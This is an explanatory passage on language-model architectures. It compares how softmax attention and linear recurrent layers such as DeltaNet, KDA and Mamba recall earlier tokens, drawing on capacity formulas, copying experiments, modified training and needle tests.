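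### The recall gap in natural text

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained five language models that differ mainly in how they pass information between tokens. One uses softmax attention, and the other four use DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet, KDA and gated linear attention (GLA), which has a forgetting gate for each entry of the key but no delta rule. Each model has about 340 million parameters and 20 layers, and was trained on 15 billion tokens of educational web text with a context length of 4,096 tokens.

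They then measured the loss on 16 million new tokens and separated out rare repeated pairs, using nearly the same criterion as *Zoology*. The table gives the softmax model's loss in nats (the unit for loss computed with natural logarithms) and the extra loss of each linear model.

| Tokens | Softmax | DeltaNet | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare repeated pairs | 0.89 | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
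| All other tokens | 2.39 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Rare token, second mention, new word before it | 5.36 | +0.15 | +0.20 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Rare token, second mention, same word before it | 2.41 | +0.66 | +0.85 | +0.63 | +0.52 |

The last two rows cover tokens whose first mention was at least 512 tokens earlier. If a text mentions Tim Rice and returns to him much later, "Tim" is an exact cue for "Rice", while "by" in "lyrics by Rice" is not. All the models predict better with an exact cue, but softmax gains the most. Its loss of 2.41 means it typically assigns the right token a probability of 9%, compared with 5% for KDA and 4% for GLA.

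These tokens are so rare that they hardly affect the average loss. They account for only about 7% of DeltaNet's total gap to softmax, but 82% of the gap for the convolution models in *Zoology*. KDA has a slightly lower average loss than softmax, so a developer comparing only average losses would miss its weaker recall.

### Changing the answer in the document

Question-answering tests can hide the gap too. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents, softmax and KDA scored almost the same. Lindqvist and Orvieto suspected the prompt's wording was the reason, since a question rarely repeats the words that come before the answer in the document.

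They therefore changed both the document and the prompt. In one example, the document says that David Bowie played the Goblin King in a film. They replaced his name throughout with a made-up one, so that a model could answer "Syrup Check" only by using the document. They then compared the usual prompt, which asks about the role, with the four words that come before the name in the document, "Goblin King (played by".

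With the usual prompt, softmax gave the substituted answer in 16.4% of cases and KDA in 14.4%. Both gave the original answer, which they could only have learned in training, about as often. With the exact four-word cue, softmax reached 73.8% and KDA 60.3%, which widened softmax's lead from 2 points to 13.5. The low scores with the usual prompt do not mean that the models ignored the document, since KDA answered 42.7% of the questions correctly with the unchanged document and 15.1% without it. A substituted answer like "Syrup Check" is also hard to produce because it does not fit the question.

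The same test on other datasets suggests that length matters.

| Dataset | Sequence length | Softmax, usual prompt | KDA, usual prompt | Softmax, four-word cue | KDA, four-word cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 309 | 7.0% | 6.6% | 54.1% | 38.8% |
| TriviaQA | 346 | 16.4% | 14.4% | 73.8% | 60.3% |
| SWDE (web pages) | 1,302 | 37.0% | 11.2% | 59.0% | 25.3% |
| Natural Questions | 1,832 | 9.0% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 12.1% |
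| FDA (regulatory documents) | 2,271 | 52.0% | 5.7% | 71.2% | 6.7% |

With the cue, KDA reaches at least 70% of softmax's score on the two short datasets but less than 10% of it on the longest. The datasets also differ in content, so length may not be the only cause. The cue tests a narrow skill, finding an earlier phrase and continuing it, as an induction head does.

### One pair for every 32 numbers

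Lindqvist and Orvieto trained small models on MQAR, the synthetic recall test from *Zoology*, to find out how much a state can hold. Plain linear attention and DeltaNet recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state, or about 32 pairs with a state of 1,024 numbers and about 128 with 4,096. Models with the same state size recalled roughly the same number of pairs whether they had 0.27 million or 4.4 million parameters. Accuracy fell gradually as the number of pairs grew.

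With a vocabulary four times as large, each pair needed 36 numbers in the state. A layer of the 340-million-parameter models has a state of 131,072 numbers, so it should recall about 3,600 pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this prediction with a single layer, raising the number of pairs step by step during training. Given 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens, plain linear attention recalled 3,018 and DeltaNet recalled 3,442.

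### How diffuse weights find the right word

These numbers are compatible with the rank bound because the bound applies to exact recall. A head whose keys have 128 entries can return at most 128 unrelated values exactly, but the model only has to give the right word a higher logit than every other word.

If the layer's eight heads store 4,096 pairs with random keys and values, the matching key in each head gets a weight of 1. Every other key gets a small positive or negative weight, typically 1/√128, or about 0.09. The absolute weights of the other keys add up to nearly 300 times the weight of the match, and their crosstalk has 32 times the energy of the signal.

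But the crosstalk spreads over all 1,024 dimensions of the output, so only about 1/1,024 of its energy falls in the direction of any one word. Each wrong word therefore gets a random logit with a variance of 32/1,024 and a typical size of 0.18. The largest of 32,000 such logits is about 0.18·√(2 ln 32,000), or 0.81. The right word has a logit of about 1, which is usually the largest.

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, turn this kind of argument into a formula. For a state of S numbers, N stored pairs and a vocabulary of V words, the probability of correct recall is about

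Φ(√(S/N) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. For the layer above, the formula gives 86%. In MQAR, the model also writes the tokens after the pairs into its state, which adds about a quarter more noise and lowers the prediction to 69%. The measured accuracies were 74% for plain linear attention and 84% for DeltaNet. The formula also fits the effect of vocabulary size. It implies that going from 8,192 to 32,768 words should raise the cost of a pair from 32 numbers to 37, close to the measured 36.

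### Recall scaling in Mamba

Koren and colleagues studied Mamba, first in a simplified form without gates and nonlinear functions, which leaves linear attention after a short convolution. They worked out from the trained weights how this simplified model solves recall. The convolution places each token next to the one before it, with the earlier token serving as the key and the later one as the value. Without the convolution, recall failed completely.

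The state of a trained model looks like random numbers, but when Koren and colleagues projected it back onto the vocabulary, they recovered an approximate table of the stored pairs. They compare the state to a hash table, a data structure that stores items under short codes computed from their keys. Here the codes are nearly perpendicular vectors, so different keys interfere only slightly.

The amount of memory this requires depends on whether the small errors cancel. If they all had the same sign, the state would have to grow with the square of the number of pairs. Because their signs vary, a state proportional to N·log V is enough with high probability. Koren and colleagues also prove that any recurrent model with fixed-precision numbers needs a state that grows at least this fast, so other update rules can reduce the memory needed per pair only by a constant factor. That factor could still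 be large, since 32 numbers of 16 bits each take up 512 bits, while specifying one of 4,096 values takes only 12.

In experiments, the simplified model's accuracy closely followed the predicted curve. The full Mamba model's accuracy fit a curve of the same form, with about half the noise. In models with several layers, accuracy depended only on the product of depth and state size. With vocabularies of up to 50,000 words, accuracy fell somewhat faster than the formula predicts.

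For each setting, they reported the best of several training runs, because they wanted to know whether a solution exists, not how often training finds it. They also gave lists of random keys and values to pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Accuracy fell as the lists grew. The largest model did best, but accuracy did not follow size among the smaller ones. These language models follow the general trend, but the results do not show that the models use their full capacity.

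### Copying before and after training

Copying a text is a harder test of memory because the model has to reproduce every token. Jelassi et al. (2024) proved in *Repeat After Me* that a two-layer Transformer can copy very long random strings, while a model with a fixed-size state cannot reliably copy a string that contains more bits than its state. The Transformer in the proof works like an induction head, but it matches the last few tokens instead of only the last one.

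Limited storage capacity does not explain their experimental results, though. They calculate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and large Mamba models have much bigger states. Yet Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as a Transformer to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters.

Jelassi and colleagues also gave pretrained models a phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, a Transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. In a related test on small models, Mamba did well if the key to look up came before the text, because it could then discard everything that did not match. It did poorly when the key came last, because it had to store the whole text.

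Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated the copying test with their language models. They used teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier tokens at each step, regardless of what it predicted. With a source text of 2,048 tokens, softmax predicted 95.4% of the copied tokens correctly and DeltaNet 56%. But DeltaNet could predict about half of the tokens from the preceding words of the passage without seeing the source, so the source raised its accuracy by only about six percentage points.

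After both models were trained specifically to copy, DeltaNet reached 99.8% on texts of 4,096 tokens, with its architecture and state size unchanged. The softmax model copied perfectly up to that length but fell to 3% at 8,192 tokens, while DeltaNet still reached 62% at 16,384. The training also reduced DeltaNet's accuracy at predicting the next token from 49.4% to 22.4% when there was no source to copy from.

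Copying is harder to learn for some linear layers than for others. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers with equal state sizes to copy 4,096 random tokens. Plain linear attention got 91% right and DeltaNet 90%, but KDA only 49%. In 44% of KDA's key channels, the trained gates erased half of the contents in less than one token, which made much of the state useless for storage. Yet KDA had the smallest recall gap of the four linear language models, so a layer's rank on a synthetic test may not carry over to natural text.

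### Repeating sentences and reweighting the loss

Ordinary text provides little training signal for recall, since only 1.7% of its tokens complete a rare repeated pair. Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the training in two ways to strengthen this signal, without adding tokens or training steps.

Sentence repetition copies passages of about 64 tokens and inserts them between later sentences of the same context. When copied text makes up about 10% of the tokens, the share of rare repeated pairs rises to 2.86%.

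The reweighted loss, which they call thresholded LongCE, gives more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context. It compares the probability p_full that the model assigns to the right token when it sees the whole context with the probability p_short that it assigns when it sees at most 512 tokens. The weight is

w = min(p_full / p_short, 5) if p_full / p_short > 2.72, and w = 1 otherwise

A token also keeps a weight of 1 if the short version contains fewer than 128 earlier tokens. The training loss is the weighted average −Σ wᵢ ln pᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where pᵢ is the full-context probability of token i. If the full context raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the token gets a weight of 3. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 is below the threshold, so the weight stays at 1. One weakness is that the rule rewards only recall that the model has already begun to learn. If a distant cue would help but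 the model cannot use it yet, the token's probabilities with the full and short contexts are about equal, and it gets no extra weight.

The table shows the results for KDA and softmax. Perplexity is the mean over WikiText and LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Model and training | Document extraction | Question answering | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
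| KDA, standard | 21.0% | 30.2% | 27.8 |
| KDA, sentence repetition | 31.1% | 30.7% | 28.2 |
| KDA, reweighted loss | 29.5% | 35.2% | 29.2 |
| KDA, both | 39.1% | 35.1% | 29.7 |
| KDA, both throughout training | 48.9% | 36.2% | 29.6 |
| Softmax, standard | 52.1% | 29.3% | 30.7 |
| Softmax, both | 65.4% | 36.1% | 32.8 |

Unless otherwise noted in the table, the changes applied only to the last 20% of training. Repetition mainly helped document extraction, where the prompt resembles the wording in the document. The reweighted loss helped with both extraction and questions. A simpler rule that counts every rare repeated pair five times raised extraction by only 2.6 points, so putting more weight on the tokens that define the gap is not enough.

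With both changes, all four linear models had a lower loss than the standard softmax model on rare repeated pairs at least 512 tokens apart. That comparison favours the linear models, because softmax also improves with the same training. Compared with a softmax model trained in the same way, their extra loss on these pairs fell from 0.33–0.56 nats to 0.22–0.34 nats. In document extraction, KDA's deficit fell only from 31 points to 26. Standard training therefore leaves some of the linear models' recall ability unused, but softmax still recalls better after the same improved training.

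### Why the needle tests are less convincing

In a needle test, a model reads a long text with a fact hidden in it and must then recall that fact. Lindqvist and Orvieto used four single-fact versions, in which the answer is a number, a UUID or a pair of words, with contexts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. The table gives averages for KDA. The last column leaves out the word-pair test.

| Training | Complete answers, usual prompt | Complete answers, exact cue | Tokens correct under teacher forcing |
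|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37% | 53% | 92% |
| Both changes, last 20% | 39% | 67% | 96% |
| Both changes, throughout | 54% | 84% | 98% |

The individual results behind these averages are erratic. When the prompt ended with a colon, Gated DeltaNet found a number in 4,000 tokens of ordinary text 72% of the time before the changes and 4% afterwards. With an exact cue, it improved from 62% to 88%. With the usual prompt, the KDA model trained with both changes throughout scored 99% on this test at 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000, so distance alone cannot explain the failure at 4,000.

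Teacher forcing makes recall look more reliable than it is. At 4,000 tokens, that KDA model predicted 96% of UUID tokens correctly but produced only 18% of UUIDs without an error. The first characters of a UUID are an exact cue for the next ones, and teacher forcing supplies them even if the model would have got them wrong.

The same applies to DeltaNet's 99.8% accuracy in copying, which amounts to about eight wrong tokens in a text of 4,096. Jelassi and colleagues count a copy as correct only if every token is right, so most of these copies would probably fail by their standard. Teacher-forced scores are good evidence that the state contains the information, but weak evidence that a model can produce a long answer unaided.

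### Does the gap persist in larger models?

The experiments with sentence repetition and the reweighted loss used models of at most 340 million parameters, with one training run per setting, so small differences between settings mean little. All the language models also used the same peak learning rate, but Okpekpe and Orvieto had found that recurrent models often learn recall only within a narrow range of learning rates, so poor tuning could explain some of the gap at this size.

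Larger and more carefully tuned linear models show a similar weakness. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained Transformers and linear models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on one trillion tokens, and used the best two or three learning rates for each. In the recall test, a model reads the birth years of five people, separated by unrelated Wikipedia text, and must give the first person's year. Without the extra text, every model scored at least 99%. With 2,000 tokens of extra text, the best 8-billion-parameter linear model scored 68%, while both Transformers of that size stayed above 97%.

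The state of each linear layer in the largest models holds about a million numbers, enough for some 29,000 pairs at the rate Lindqvist and Orvieto measured, so five birth years cannot fill it. Allen-Zhu also thinks a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause and suspects that the models have not learned to keep the facts while processing other text. The delta rule gave no consistent advantage. Linear models did much better on tests with a single artificial needle, probably because an odd sentence about a magic number stands out more than a birth year does.

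Allen-Zhu does not rule out that longer training or better data would close the gap, and recommends including retrieval examples from early in training. Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments with 60-million-parameter models support starting early. Repeating sentences in the last tenth of training raised accuracy with exact cues by 8 points, while repeating them from the first step raised it by 21 points with the same increase in general loss. These studies did not test such training on a linear model with billions of parameters, so it is uncertain how much of the gap it would close in a model of that size.
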